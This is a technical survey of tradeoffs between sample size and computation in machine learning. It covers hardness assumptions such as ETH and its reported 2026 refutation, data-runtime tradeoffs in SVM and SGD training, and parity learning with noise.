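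Blanc and colleagues had to get around an obstacle that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found in 2008. If certain standard kinds of reduction could prove that RP ≠ NP makes some class impossible to learn in polynomial time, however many examples the learner has, then the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes of problems above NP, and most complexity theorists believe that it does not collapse.

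The SAT reduction belongs to one of those kinds, but it works only for learners that use few examples. It runs the learner on sources of labels that match no rule in the class, and relies on one batch of m guessed labels happening to agree with the right rule. A learner that could draw many more examples would almost never get such a batch, so the reduction would fail. The result therefore proves a gap but does not prove that the class is intractable, and the class is in fact tractable.

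### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If RP ≠ NP, log n examples are too few for a fast learner and O(n) are enough, which leaves a wide gap. To narrow it, Blanc and colleagues used a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas that are an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three literals. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that no randomised algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn). This implies that, for some smaller constant c′ > 0, a learner with c′n examples needs more than 2^(c′n) time. Increasing the data by a constant factor would then save an exponential amount of computation.

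In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms, both found by AI, that refute the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), apart from a polynomial factor. As n grows, this exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's algorithm, presented in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also counts the satisfying assignments and comes with a machine-checked proof.

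The sharp threshold is therefore no longer supported, and it is false for a class built from 3-SAT formulas. Once a learner has seen one example labelled 1, it can find the first satisfying assignment by fixing the variables one at a time and running the new algorithm after each choice. This learner needs only O(1/ε) examples and less than 2^(cn) time, for any constant c > 0 and large enough n. No practical problem has become easier, though. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this design beats older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

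Blanc and colleagues had obtained even larger gaps by assuming that some problem in NTIME(p(n)) takes randomised time 2^(c·p(n)). This assumption is false too. Fortnow quotes an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that an ordinary machine can solve every problem in NTIME(T) in time

2^O(T (log log T)³ / √log T).

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) presents this simulation. The fraction (log log T)³ / √log T tends slowly to 0 as T grows. With T = p(n), the exponent is therefore smaller than c·p(n) for every constant c > 0 once n is large enough.

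The theorem itself still holds, because its second property turns any lower bound on the time needed to solve NP problems into a lower bound on the number of examples. The table gives the result for each assumption, where c is some positive constant and γ can be any positive constant.

| Assumption about randomised algorithms | Too few examples for a fast learner | Enough examples | Status in December 2026 |
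|---|---|---|---|
| RP ≠ NP | O(log n) | O(n) | open |
| 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^(1−γ)) time | n^(1−γ) | O(n) | open |
| Some problem in NTIME(p(n)) takes more than 2^(p(n)^(1−γ)) time | p(n)^(1−γ) | O(p(n)) | open |
| 3-SAT takes 2^(cn) time (ETH) | cn | O(n) | refuted |
| Some problem in NTIME(p(n)) takes 2^(c·p(n)) time | c·p(n) | O(p(n)) | refuted |

"Fast" means polynomial time in the first row. The time limit is much higher in the other rows, for example 2^(n^(1−γ)) steps in the second.

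The second assumption comes from *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the assumption's deterministic version is equivalent to a hypothesis Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, and extends the equivalence to randomised algorithms. The new algorithms do not contradict the assumption, because n / √log n eventually exceeds n^(1−γ) for every γ > 0. If a learner used n^(1−γ) examples and 2^(n^(1−γ)) time, the reduction would solve SAT in time 2^O(n^(1−γ)), which the assumption rules out. Under this assumption, a slow learner needs only a constant number of examples, while a fast learner needs almost n (more than n^0.99 when γ = 0.01).

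The third row needs a separate assumption, because the hardness of SAT on n-bit instances does not imply that other problems are much harder than SAT on instances of the same length. The simulation of NTIME(T) leaves this assumption open for the same reason that the new algorithms leave the second assumption open.

The refutation does not affect the first row either. Whether P = NP and whether RP = NP both remain open. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general. Solving all of them in subexponential time would require a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^(n^o(1)), and OpenAI's algorithm is far slower than that.

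The gaps of Decatur and colleagues and of Servedio also still hold, because one-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms and the new algorithms are much slower than polynomial time. But these gaps assume that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption than RP ≠ NP. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain that nobody knows whether problems that are hard in the worst case are also hard on typical inputs, or whether such hardness makes secure cryptography possible. If NP problems are hard but one-way functions do not exist, the gap from SAT still holds, but the proofs based on cryptography no longer apply.

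Other results assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) uses one such assumption to show that efficient learners cannot learn certain rules that depend on only a few of the input's variables. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on two encryption standards that use structured lattices. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the attack is far too slow to threaten the standards at the sizes in use. The attack gives little reason to doubt hardness results based on unstructured lattices, and three companion papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative to the two standards.

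### Realistic sources of data

One might object that these gaps depend on strange distributions. In the SAT class, the lower bound needs a distribution in which φ appears often. A uniformly random input almost never contains φ, so a learner could answer 0 everywhere without seeing any examples.

Some gaps do hold for uniformly random inputs, and Decatur and colleagues proved theirs in that setting. Blanc and colleagues also changed the SAT construction so that the label depends only on the position and every input reveals a bit of the encoded solution. The formula no longer appears in the examples, so an unlimited learner has to identify it from the labels and needs up to O(n/ε) of them. A gap then requires solutions much longer than n bits, which in turn requires the assumption in the third row of the table.

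A more general answer, called samplable PAC learning, is to allow every distribution that an efficient program could generate. The class described earlier from *Samplability makes learning easier* needs far fewer examples in this setting, and Blanc and colleagues show that some computational hardness disappears too. They again use rules that output 0 outside a set that efficient sources rarely generate inputs from. Inside the set, the labels now come from a pseudorandom function, and a fast program can check whether an input is in the set.

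In ordinary PAC learning, the distribution can concentrate on the set, and the learner must then learn a pseudorandom function. If the source is efficient, memorising labels works as before and takes only polynomial time. The result assumes that one-way functions and suitable sets both exist. The second assumption is a new conjecture that would itself imply P ≠ NP.

The objection therefore applies to some hard problems, but it does not remove the gaps in this section. A short program can generate the hard distribution for the SAT class, which consists of one fixed formula and a random position. Servedio's hard distributions are equally easy to generate, because a program can store the encrypted key.

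A stronger form of the objection requires the rules, as well as the inputs, to come from efficient processes. The SAT class then needs one-way functions after all. To label its examples, a source needs the solution to a formula that no fast algorithm can solve. If an efficient process could turn random bits into hard formulas together with their solutions, the function from the bits to the formula would be one-way, because anyone who inverted it could rerun the process and get a solution. In a related result from 1993, Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved that if one-way functions do not exist, efficient learners can learn typical rules from every class when the data comes from an efficient source.

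### Larger predictors

Limited computation can also force a learner to output a larger predictor. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) proves this, assuming one-way functions exist. In its basic construction, each rule has a hidden string P of α bits. The input is another α-bit string, and the label records whether both strings have a 1 in an odd number of positions.

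If P is random, a predictor that stores far fewer than α bits does hardly better than guessing. But suppose a pseudorandom generator made P from a seed of λ bits, where α could be λ^5. A learner with unlimited computation can find the seed and store only that in its predictor, which regenerates P when needed. An efficient learner cannot tell P from a random string, so it has to store about α bits. It can find them by Gaussian elimination, but it needs more examples to determine all of P than the unlimited learner needs to determine the seed.

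Garg and colleagues also make the inputs much shorter than P by letting part of each input select the positions that matter. If the predictor must stay accurate when an adversary slightly alters its inputs, an efficient learner may need even more parameters. Garg and colleagues suggest that computational limits might help explain why small neural networks are less accurate than larger ones, but it is not known whether the effect occurs in real learning problems.

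## How extra examples shorten training

Decatur and colleagues, Servedio, and Blanc and colleagues designed their classes to prove a gap. On more ordinary problems, a learner with surplus examples can often save time by using a less thorough procedure. *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer, 2011) describes this with a curve T(m), the shortest runtime in which a learner given m examples can come within ε of the error of the best hypothesis in the class. T(m) is infinite when m is below the sample complexity. As m increases past that point, T(m) never rises, because a learner can ignore examples it doesn't need, and the amount it falls is the runtime that the extra examples can save.

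In a talk, Shalev-Shwartz (2011) lists three ways to reduce training time. The learner can search a larger hypothesis class that is easier to search, minimise an easier loss, or minimise the loss less exactly. Each tends to raise the test error for a training set of a given size, and extra examples bring it back down.

### A larger class that is easier to search

Decatur and colleagues used the example of an OR of k ANDs of literals over n bits. When k = 3, these rules are called three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas. An insurer might use one to accept anyone who meets all the conditions on at least one of three lists. Each AND can take 3^n forms, so there are at most 3^(3n) such rules. With n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class formula gives about 6,700 examples.

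Finding a formula that fits those examples is NP-hard, and there are about 10^143 candidates. A learner can avoid this search by rewriting the rule. For example, "(x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ OR x₄" is true exactly when "x₁ OR x₃ OR x₄" and "x₂ OR x₃ OR x₄" are both true. In general, the original formula is equivalent to the AND of all clauses that join one literal from each of its three ANDs with OR. If the formula is true, all the literals in one of its ANDs are true, and every clause contains one of them, so every clause is true. If the formula is false, each AND contains a false literal, and the clause made from those three literals is false.

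Every three-term DNF formula can therefore be written as an AND of three-literal clauses, and Valiant's algorithm learns these quickly by deleting clauses. The 100 variables have 200 literals, so there are 200³ = 8 million ways to fill a clause. Any subset of these clauses could be the rule, so there are at most 2^8,000,000 rules, and the finite-class formula gives about 110 million examples. Checking every clause against every example would take about ten days at a billion checks a second. The learned formula is usually improper, because the remaining clauses need not be equivalent to any three-term DNF formula.

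Both figures are upper bounds, so the example shows a way to train faster but does not prove that fast training needs extra examples. The larger figure is too high because it counts most clauses six times, once for each order of their literals. Counting each clause once lowers it to about 19 million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that some other fast learner might need only on the order of n/ε examples.

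One apparent gap between the number of examples needed with and without a limit on computation has nearly closed. Suppose the learner sees pairs from a list of n players, with a label for which of the two is better, and has to do nearly as well as the best ranking of all n. This takes on the order of n/ε² examples, but finding a nearly optimal ranking is hard unless RP = NP. A fast learner can instead keep a table with the majority label for each pair. The table need not be consistent with any ranking, and filling it takes on the order of n²/ε² examples. *The Sample-Computational Tradeoff* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) describes a later, efficient algorithm by Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz that needs only about n log³n/ε² examples. Its runtime grows roughly as n⁴, compared with n² for the table, so extra examples still save some time, but they are no longer necessary for learning in polynomial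 time.

### A proved gap for sparse halfspaces

In *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) gave the first proof of a gap for a natural problem of this kind, under an assumption about random formulas. Each input is a list of n numbers, all 0 except for at most three, which are 1 or −1. For example, a list like this can represent a three-word search query from a vocabulary of n words. A halfspace classifies an input by comparing a weighted sum of its numbers with a threshold. The setting is agnostic, which means that there may be no halfspace that fits the data perfectly. If there were one, a fast learner could find such a halfspace by linear programming.

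The class has VC dimension n + 1, so O(n/ε²) examples are enough for a slow learner. A learner that uses a table of all possible inputs is fast but needs about n³/ε² examples. Daniely and colleagues reduce this number by grouping the inputs by the position and sign of their first non-zero number. Within a group, that number always adds the same amount to the total, so only the other two matter. For inputs with two non-zero numbers, an extension of the ranking algorithm learns efficiently from about n log³n/ε² examples. There are about 2n groups, so the full method needs about n² log³n/ε² examples.

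The lower bound relies on an assumption that Uriel Feige proposed in 2002 about random 3CNF formulas, which are ANDs of randomly chosen three-literal clauses. Suppose a formula has n variables and 6n clauses. Any one assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and all 6n clauses with probability (7/8)^(6n), or about 0.449^n. There are 2^n assignments, so the probability that any of them satisfies the whole formula is at most about 0.898^n. Almost every such formula is therefore unsatisfiable, but this counting argument does not prove that any particular formula is.

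A refutation algorithm must recognise almost all random formulas as typical, but it must not call a formula typical if some assignment satisfies all but a small fraction of the clauses. Feige assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this when the number of clauses per variable is a large constant. More clauses make the task easier. *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas* (Feige and Ofek, 2007) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that proves most formulas with n variables and on the order of n^1.5 clauses unsatisfiable, but leaves open the case where the number of clauses is proportional to n.

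To connect this with learning, Daniely and colleagues use a variant in which a clause holds when at least two of its three literals are true. Feige had shown that, under the same assumption, it is hard to distinguish a random formula of this kind from one in which some assignment satisfies nearly three-quarters of the clauses.

Each clause becomes a labelled example. For instance, the clause with literals "not x₂", "x₃" and "x₆" becomes an input with −1 in position 2, 1 in positions 3 and 6, and the label 1. With probability 1/2, we then reverse all the signs, including the label's. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, an assignment is a list of weights, and the halfspace with those weights classifies an example correctly exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause.

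Suppose a fast learner needed only O(n/ε²) examples. We could train it on a sample 1% the size of a long formula and test its predictor on all the clauses. If some assignment satisfies nearly three-quarters of them, the best halfspace is wrong on about 26%, and a learner with ε = 0.01 is wrong on at most about 27%. If the formula is random, the labels are coin flips, so the predictor is wrong on about half of the clauses the learner has not seen. A threshold of 37.5% separates the two error rates, so the learner would give a fast refutation algorithm. The argument would fail if the learner needed far more examples, because it could then memorise most of the clauses.

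If refutation stays hard with n^(1+μ) clauses, for some μ below 0.5, the same proof shows that O(n^(1+μ)/ε²) examples are too few for a fast learner. Daniely and colleagues conjecture that about n^1.5/ε² are enough. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, n is 10,000, n^1.5 is 1 million and n² is 100 million, so much about the size of the gap is still unknown.

The 3-SAT algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 do not by themselves break Feige's assumption, which concerns only polynomial-time algorithms. They run in 2^o(n) time, which is still far more than polynomial. They also decide satisfiability, which is a different task from distinguishing a random formula from one in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the clauses. Both formulas can be unsatisfiable, and a 3-SAT algorithm would then give the same answer for each. The new algorithms do rule out the stronger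 assumption that proving random formulas unsatisfiable takes 2^(cn) time.

### Convex relaxation

A learner can also choose from a series of larger and larger classes. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation* (Chandrasekaran and Jordan, 2012) does this with convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. A computer can usually find the point of a convex set nearest to a given point quickly, if it can quickly check whether a point belongs to the set. If the right set is too hard to compute with, the learner can use a larger, simpler set that contains it, called a relaxation.

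In one of their examples, the unknown is a square matrix with p entries. Each row and its matching column stand for the same person, who belongs to one of two camps. An entry is 1 if its two people are in the same camp and −1 if they are not. The learner receives n copies of the matrix, each with independent random noise of variance 1 added to every entry. It averages the copies and outputs the point nearest to the average in some convex set that contains all the possible matrices. The goal is an expected squared error of at most 1, summed over all entries.

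A smaller set removes more noise because the output must stay within the set and so cannot include noise that points out of it. A larger set leaves more noise in the output, so the learner needs more copies to average it away. The table lists four sets, from smallest to largest.

| Convex set | Copies needed | Time to average | Time to find the nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut polytope, the smallest convex set containing all the possible matrices | c₁√p | p^1.5 | more than polynomial, with known methods |
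| Elliptope, the set of all correlation matrices | c₂√p | p^1.5 | p^2.25 |
| Nuclear norm ball, which limits the sum of a matrix's singular values | c₃√p | p^1.5 | p^1.5 |
| Euclidean ball, which limits the sum of the squared entries | order of p | p² | p |

The constants satisfy c₁ < c₂ < c₃. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, p is a million, and Chandrasekaran and Jordan's bound for the nuclear norm ball is 5,997 copies. Replacing the elliptope with this ball makes finding the nearest point about 30,000 times faster, ignoring constants, and increases the number of copies needed by only a constant factor.

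Finding the nearest point in the Euclidean ball is very fast, but averaging a million copies takes longer than the whole procedure for the nuclear norm ball. A learner that has a million copies would therefore finish sooner by discarding most of them and using the nuclear norm ball.

Chandrasekaran and Jordan compare only upper bounds on runtime. They do not try to prove that a learner with few copies must be slow, because proving lower bounds on runtime is a central open problem even without a limit on data. In this example, the fast methods come within a constant factor of the slow method's bound on the number of copies, so unlimited computation may save very little data. The difference is larger when the matrix is zero except for one small block in an unknown place. For a block with about p^(1/4) rows, the slow method needs on the order of p^(1/4) log p copies and the fast one needs on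 the order of √p.

### An easier loss

A learner can also keep the class and change the loss. Shalev-Shwartz considers halfspaces with noisy labels, where the probability that the label is 1 rises from 0 to 1 across a band of width about µ around the boundary. Labels are therefore almost random close to the boundary and become reliable farther away.

The goal is a low probability of error, which is hard to minimise directly because it is not a convex function of the weights. The direct method in the talk needs about 1/(µε)² examples and time exponential in 1/(µε). GLM-Tron, a faster algorithm, instead makes the predicted probabilities close to the true ones in squared error. The extra probability of error is at most the square root of this squared error, so guaranteeing that it stays below ε means getting the squared error below ε², which takes more data. About 1/(µε)⁴ examples and a similar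 number of steps are enough. For µ = ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the direct method needs 10,000 examples and about 10^43 steps, while GLM-Tron needs 100 million of each.

Whether extra examples can shorten training depends on the type of noise. Without noise, an efficient learner needs no extra examples. If the noise can be arbitrary, no amount of data is enough for an efficient learner, under a cryptographic assumption.

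With arbitrary noise, an easier loss can also lead the learner to a worse predictor. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for learning halfspaces, minimises the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the number of errors. The hinge loss is zero when an input is on the correct side of the boundary by at least a chosen margin γ, and it grows steadily as the input moves toward the boundary and past it. Shalev-Shwartz explains that the SVM's test error is guaranteed to be at most ε plus 1 + 1/γ times the share of inputs that the best halfspace gets wrong or gets right by less than the margin. If that share is 2% and γ = 0.1, the bound is 22% plus ε, and more data reduces only ε.

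### Less exact optimisation

Many learners improve their predictor step by step, and they can save time by stopping early. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, analyse this by splitting the excess of the learner's test loss over that of the best possible predictor into three parts:

- the approximation error, because the best predictor in the class may be worse than the best possible one;
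- the estimation error, because the learner minimises the loss on its training examples instead of the test loss;
- the optimisation error, because the learner stops before it has fully minimised the training loss.

A learner with little data and plenty of time can make the optimisation error negligible, and classical sample bounds then describe the remaining error. When time is the limit, the learner does better to use it on more examples than on reducing the optimisation error far below the estimation error.

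Extra examples change which algorithms are best. Gradient descent uses every training example at each step, while SGD uses one. To bring the training loss within ρ of its minimum, gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ρ), and SGD a number proportional to 1/ρ. Reducing ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles the number of steps for gradient descent and multiplies it by a hundred for SGD. But with a million examples, one step of gradient descent takes as much computation as a million steps of SGD, and training seldom requires such a small ρ. Bottou and Bousquet compared bounds for four algorithms on convex losses. The two that use one example per step were the worst at minimising the training loss but the best at reaching a low test loss in a given time.

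The same split explains how surplus data shortens training. Suppose a learner has to reach a fixed test loss. With barely enough examples, the estimation error takes up almost all of the excess loss that the target allows, so the optimisation error has to be tiny. More examples reduce the estimation error, which leaves room for a larger optimisation error, so the learner can stop training sooner.

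Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *SVM Optimization*, worked this out for PEGASOS, a version of SGD for SVMs. If m₀ is the smallest number of examples that allows the target, their bound on the training time is proportional to

1 / (1 − √(m₀/m))².

This equals 1 with unlimited data, 4 with four times the minimum, and nearly 12 with twice the minimum, and it grows without limit as m falls towards m₀. Most of the saving therefore comes from the first few multiples of m₀, and extra data beyond that helps very little.

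They also measured the effect on two datasets. On one, the task was to recognise the topic of Reuters news stories, and the lowest error achievable with the full dataset was about 5.05%. For target errors slightly above that, 10–20% more examples cut the number of training steps about fivefold. On the other, which concerns types of forest, four times as much data made training about ten times faster.

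This works because the time a PEGASOS step takes does not depend on the size of the dataset. SVM-Light, an older program, took 1,371 seconds to reach 5.25% error on the news stories with 330,000 examples, and 4.4 hours with 700,000, so its users would have saved time by discarding the extra examples. *Beating SGD*, by Hazan, Koren and Srebro, presents a later algorithm that learns linear SVMs in less time than it would take to read the whole training set the task requires.

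### Reusing old examples

Wang, Wang and Srebro (2016) argue in *Reducing Runtime by Recycling Samples* that plain SGD should use a new example at every step when the number of steps is limited but the supply of fresh examples is not. Reusing examples increases the estimation error and hardly helps SGD reduce the optimisation error.

Some newer methods benefit from reusing examples. SGD's steps are noisy because each one relies on a single example. A method called SAG removes much of this noise by storing the most recent gradient for every example and combining the stored gradients at each step. An example's gradient describes how small changes to the parameters would affect the loss on that example. The stored gradients help only when SAG returns to the same examples. With a smaller training set, it returns sooner and reduces the optimisation error faster, but the estimation error is larger.

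Wang and colleagues tested this tradeoff on five datasets, repeating each experiment 500 times. On the forest data with 8,000 steps, SAG did best with 1,200 examples, each used about seven times on average. Its test error was 26.0%, compared with 28.3% with 8,000 fresh examples. With only 1,000 steps, fresh examples were best because SAG had too few steps to benefit from the information it had stored.

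The explanation is partly heuristic. Under worst-case bounds, reuse has no advantage for any of these methods. It has an advantage in the analysis only if the estimation error is smaller than its worst-case bound, as it often is in practice. In the experiments, the benefit was clearest on two datasets with few features, which fits this explanation.

The order of the examples matters too. When SDCA, a related method, went through the data in a new random order on each pass, the best number of training examples was usually 90–97% of the number of steps. Most of the improvement in each pass came early, so it worked best to finish one full pass and stop shortly after starting the next.

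## How extra runtime saves examples

A learner with too few examples for a fast method can sometimes succeed by searching longer. The standard problem for studying this tradeoff is learning parity with noise. The learner receives uniformly random n-bit strings, each with a label that records whether the string has an odd number of 1s in a secret subset of positions. Noise flips each label independently with probability η, and the learner has to find the subset.

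Without noise, Gaussian elimination finds the secret from slightly more than n examples in about n³ steps. It adds examples, tracking only whether each sum is odd or even, until it has isolated each unknown.

Noise ruins this method because errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, give the exact rate: the sum of s labels is right with probability

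½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

With n = 60 and η = 0.05, elimination typically adds together about 30 examples to isolate one bit of the secret, and the result is right only 52% of the time.

Exhaustive search tests all 2^60 possible secrets against the data, without adding examples together, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. With about 140 examples, it has a 99% chance of finding the right secret. But testing one secret on one example counts as a check, and at a billion checks a second the search would take about 5,000 years.

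### Adding examples block by block

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm isolates each bit by adding only a few examples. To find a few that cancel in the right places, it needs a very large collection to choose from. For n = 60, with three blocks of 20 bits, it works like this:

1. Draw 3 × 2^20 examples, about 3.1 million.
2. Sort them into groups by their last 20 bits. There are 2^20 possible groups, about a million. In each group, pick one example at random, add it to all the others, and discard it. Inputs in the same group cancel in the last block, so every sum has zeros there. At least 2 × 2^20 sums remain, each made from two examples.
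3. Do the same with the middle block. At least 2^20 sums remain, each made from four of the original examples, and their last 40 bits are all zero.
4. Look for a sum whose first block is a 1 followed by 19 zeros. That block is random, with about a million possible values, so one of the million sums has the right value with probability 63%. Its label is an estimate of the first bit of the secret.

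The estimate combines four labels, so it is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.9⁴, or 83%. Blum and colleagues repeat the procedure on new batches and take a majority vote. Twenty-five votes per bit are enough to get all 60 bits right with 99% confidence. The same batches can be reused for every bit, so the total is about 125 million examples.

At this size, the learner can finish with only one batch of 3.1 million examples. After step 3, it has a million equations that involve only the first 20 bits of the secret. It can test all 2^20 values of those bits on about 150 equations that have no original examples in common, and then repeat the procedure for the other two blocks. The search takes about 500 million checks, compared with 1.6 × 10^20 for exhaustive search.

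Using more blocks makes each batch smaller but the final sums less reliable. With five blocks of 12 bits, a batch has only 20,480 examples, but each final sum combines 16 labels and is right only 59% of the time, so the learner needs more equations than one batch can supply.

With noise as low as 5%, though, repeated Gaussian elimination is better than either method. The learner draws 60 examples and runs elimination on them, starting again with new examples if it fails. All 60 labels are right 4.6% of the time, and some sets of 60 do not determine the secret, so it takes about 75 attempts on average. Those attempts use about 4,500 examples and 16 million steps, plus a few more examples to recognise the right answer. At 25% noise, the block method is faster, taking about 6 × 10^10 steps compared with about 2 × 10^13 for repeated elimination.

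For general n, Blum and colleagues use about ½ log₂ n blocks of 2n/log₂ n bits each. Each final sum combines about √n/2 examples, so a majority vote needs 2^O(√n) repetitions, which is small compared with the size of a batch.

Vadim Lyubashevsky adapted the algorithm in 2005 to work with far fewer examples. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) explains that the adapted version makes new examples by adding together random sets of old ones. For instance, 1,000 examples have about 8 trillion sums of five. The sums are not fully independent, but the analysis shows that they are close enough for random inputs. In the general method, each sum combines on the order of n/log n examples, so the new labels are already very noisy and the learner can do fewer rounds of adding. Fewer rounds mean longer blocks, and the algorithm takes more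 time because each extra bit in a block doubles the number of groups.

The table compares the methods. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the running times of the last three.

| Method | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination, no noise | about n | n³ |
| Exhaustive search | order n | 2^n |
| Repeated elimination and its refinements | order n | 2^O(ηn) |
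| Lyubashevsky | n^(1+γ), for a small constant γ > 0 | 2^O(n/log log n) |
| Blum, Kalai and Wasserman | 2^O(n/log n) | 2^O(n/log n) |

At a constant noise rate, the last two rows show the tradeoff most clearly. A learner can reduce the number of examples it needs from nearly exponential to slightly more than n, but its running time increases because the log n in the exponent becomes log log n.

Kothari and colleagues note that nobody has improved on either algorithm asymptotically in over 20 years. Their own algorithms match these two in examples and time but solve a different task. When the labels are coin flips, the new algorithms prove that no secret fits much more than half of them.

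Nobody has proved that a learner with few examples must be slow on this problem. People believe it mostly because many attempts to find a fast one have failed, and cryptographers have relied on it for encryption. Aggarwal and colleagues support it with a reduction for low noise rates such as 1/√n. They show that a fast learner at these rates could be used, for every error-correcting code of a certain kind, either to correct random errors in that code or to distinguish noisy codewords of its dual code from random strings. Nobody knows how to do either efficiently for all such codes, but the assumption that both are hard for the same code is new and little studied.

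### Learners that use only averages

Many learning algorithms use examples only to estimate averages, such as how often bit 7 agrees with the label. Michael Kearns formalized this in the statistical query model, where the learner asks for the probability that a random labelled example has some property and receives an answer that is off by at most a tolerance τ. Estimating the answer from data takes about 1/τ² examples.

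Kearns showed how to convert any efficient statistical query learner into one that tolerates randomly flipped labels. This works because random flips distort the averages these learners use in a predictable way that the learner can correct. Servedio describes how this applies to halfspaces, among other classes. Gaussian elimination does not fit the model because it uses each label exactly, and a single wrong label can change its answer.

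Average labels don't reveal a parity to a learner that looks at only some of its bits. Suppose the secret contains positions 1, 2 and 3. Among inputs with any fixed values in positions 1 and 2, exactly half have the label 1, so a learner that looks at only those two bits sees no connection with the label. It sees one only when it tests all three bits together.

The general argument uses the fact that different parities are uncorrelated, since any two agree on exactly half of all inputs. For any query, each secret gives a difference between the true answer and the answer the query would have if the labels were coin flips. Because the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of these differences sum to at most 1/4 over all 2^n secrets, so at most 1/(4τ²) secrets can shift the answer by more than τ. For every other secret, the coin-flip answer is within the tolerance, and a learner given that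 answer finds out only that its secret is not one of those few.

With n = 60 and a tolerance of τ = 0.001, each query takes about a million examples to answer and eliminates at most 250,000 secrets, so eliminating all 2^60 takes over four trillion queries. To use only a thousand queries, the learner would need a tolerance so small that each answer takes nearly 5 × 10^15 examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general theorem that a statistical query learner for parities needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. The theorem does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

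Blum and colleagues also considered queries about several examples at once, such as the probability that two random inputs have the same label. They proved that queries about groups of up to O(log n) examples are no more useful than queries about single examples, at least for a learner that only has to do noticeably better than guessing. This limit doesn't apply to their block algorithm, because it picks out particular examples and adds them together. If the secret lies within the first O(log n · log log n) bits, the algorithm learns it from noisy data in polynomial time, which no statistical query learner can do.

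SGD, which averages gradients over examples, has similar trouble learning parities of many bits. Networks can learn parities of a few bits, however, and can learn longer ones if they are given labels for intermediate steps.

### Memory as a third resource

Gaussian elimination has to store its equations. For n = 1,000, it stores up to 1,000 equations of 1,001 bits each, or about 125 kilobytes. A learner could use far less memory by keeping one candidate secret, testing it on new examples until it fails, and then trying the next. A wrong candidate takes two examples on average to rule out, so this learner needs little more than 1,000 bits of memory but may use about 2^1001 examples.

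Ran Raz proved in 2016 that any learner for parities on n bits without noise needs exponentially many examples if it has less than n²/25 bits of memory. For n = 1,000, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. The learner sees each example only once, but the result holds however long it computes between examples, so extra runtime does not compensate for the missing memory.

The rough reason is that each example halves the number of possible secrets only if the learner still has the equation when it needs it. Determining the secret takes about n equations of about n bits each, so storing them all takes about n² bits. The hard part of the theorem is showing that no cleverer summary of the data does much better.

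This result, like the one for statistical queries, needs no unproved assumption. But it applies only to learners with limited memory, not to one that can store n² bits.

### Hidden signs in a noisy tensor

For dense parities, the known algorithms give only a few separate tradeoffs between examples and time. In a sparse version of the problem, the learner can gradually trade more runtime for fewer examples. The secret is a list x of n signs, each 1 or −1. Each example consists of k random positions and the product of the signs there, which noise reverses with probability η. All the possible products form a tensor, an array with k indices where a matrix has two, and the examples are noisy observations of random entries. In a closely related problem, tensor PCA (principal component analysis), the learner sees every entry with random noise added and has to find the hidden direction x.

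Suppose k = 3, and four examples name the positions {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}. Each position appears twice, so without noise the signs cancel when we multiply the four labels, and the product is 1 whatever x is. With noise, the product is 1 with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)⁴, by the same formula as before. If the labels were coin flips, the product would be 1 half the time. A learner can therefore detect that a secret exists by finding many groups of examples whose signs cancel.

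With about n^(k/2) examples, some pairs name exactly the same positions, and fast algorithms can use coincidences of this kind. With fewer examples, the learner has to look for larger patterns, which takes longer. Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, gives an algorithm that recovers x in time n^(D+O(1)) from

m ≥ C_k · n^(k/2) / (D^(k/2 − 1) · (1 − 2η)²)

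examples, where D controls the size of the patterns and C_k depends only on k. When k is even, x and −x give identical products, so the algorithm can recover x only up to an overall change of sign.

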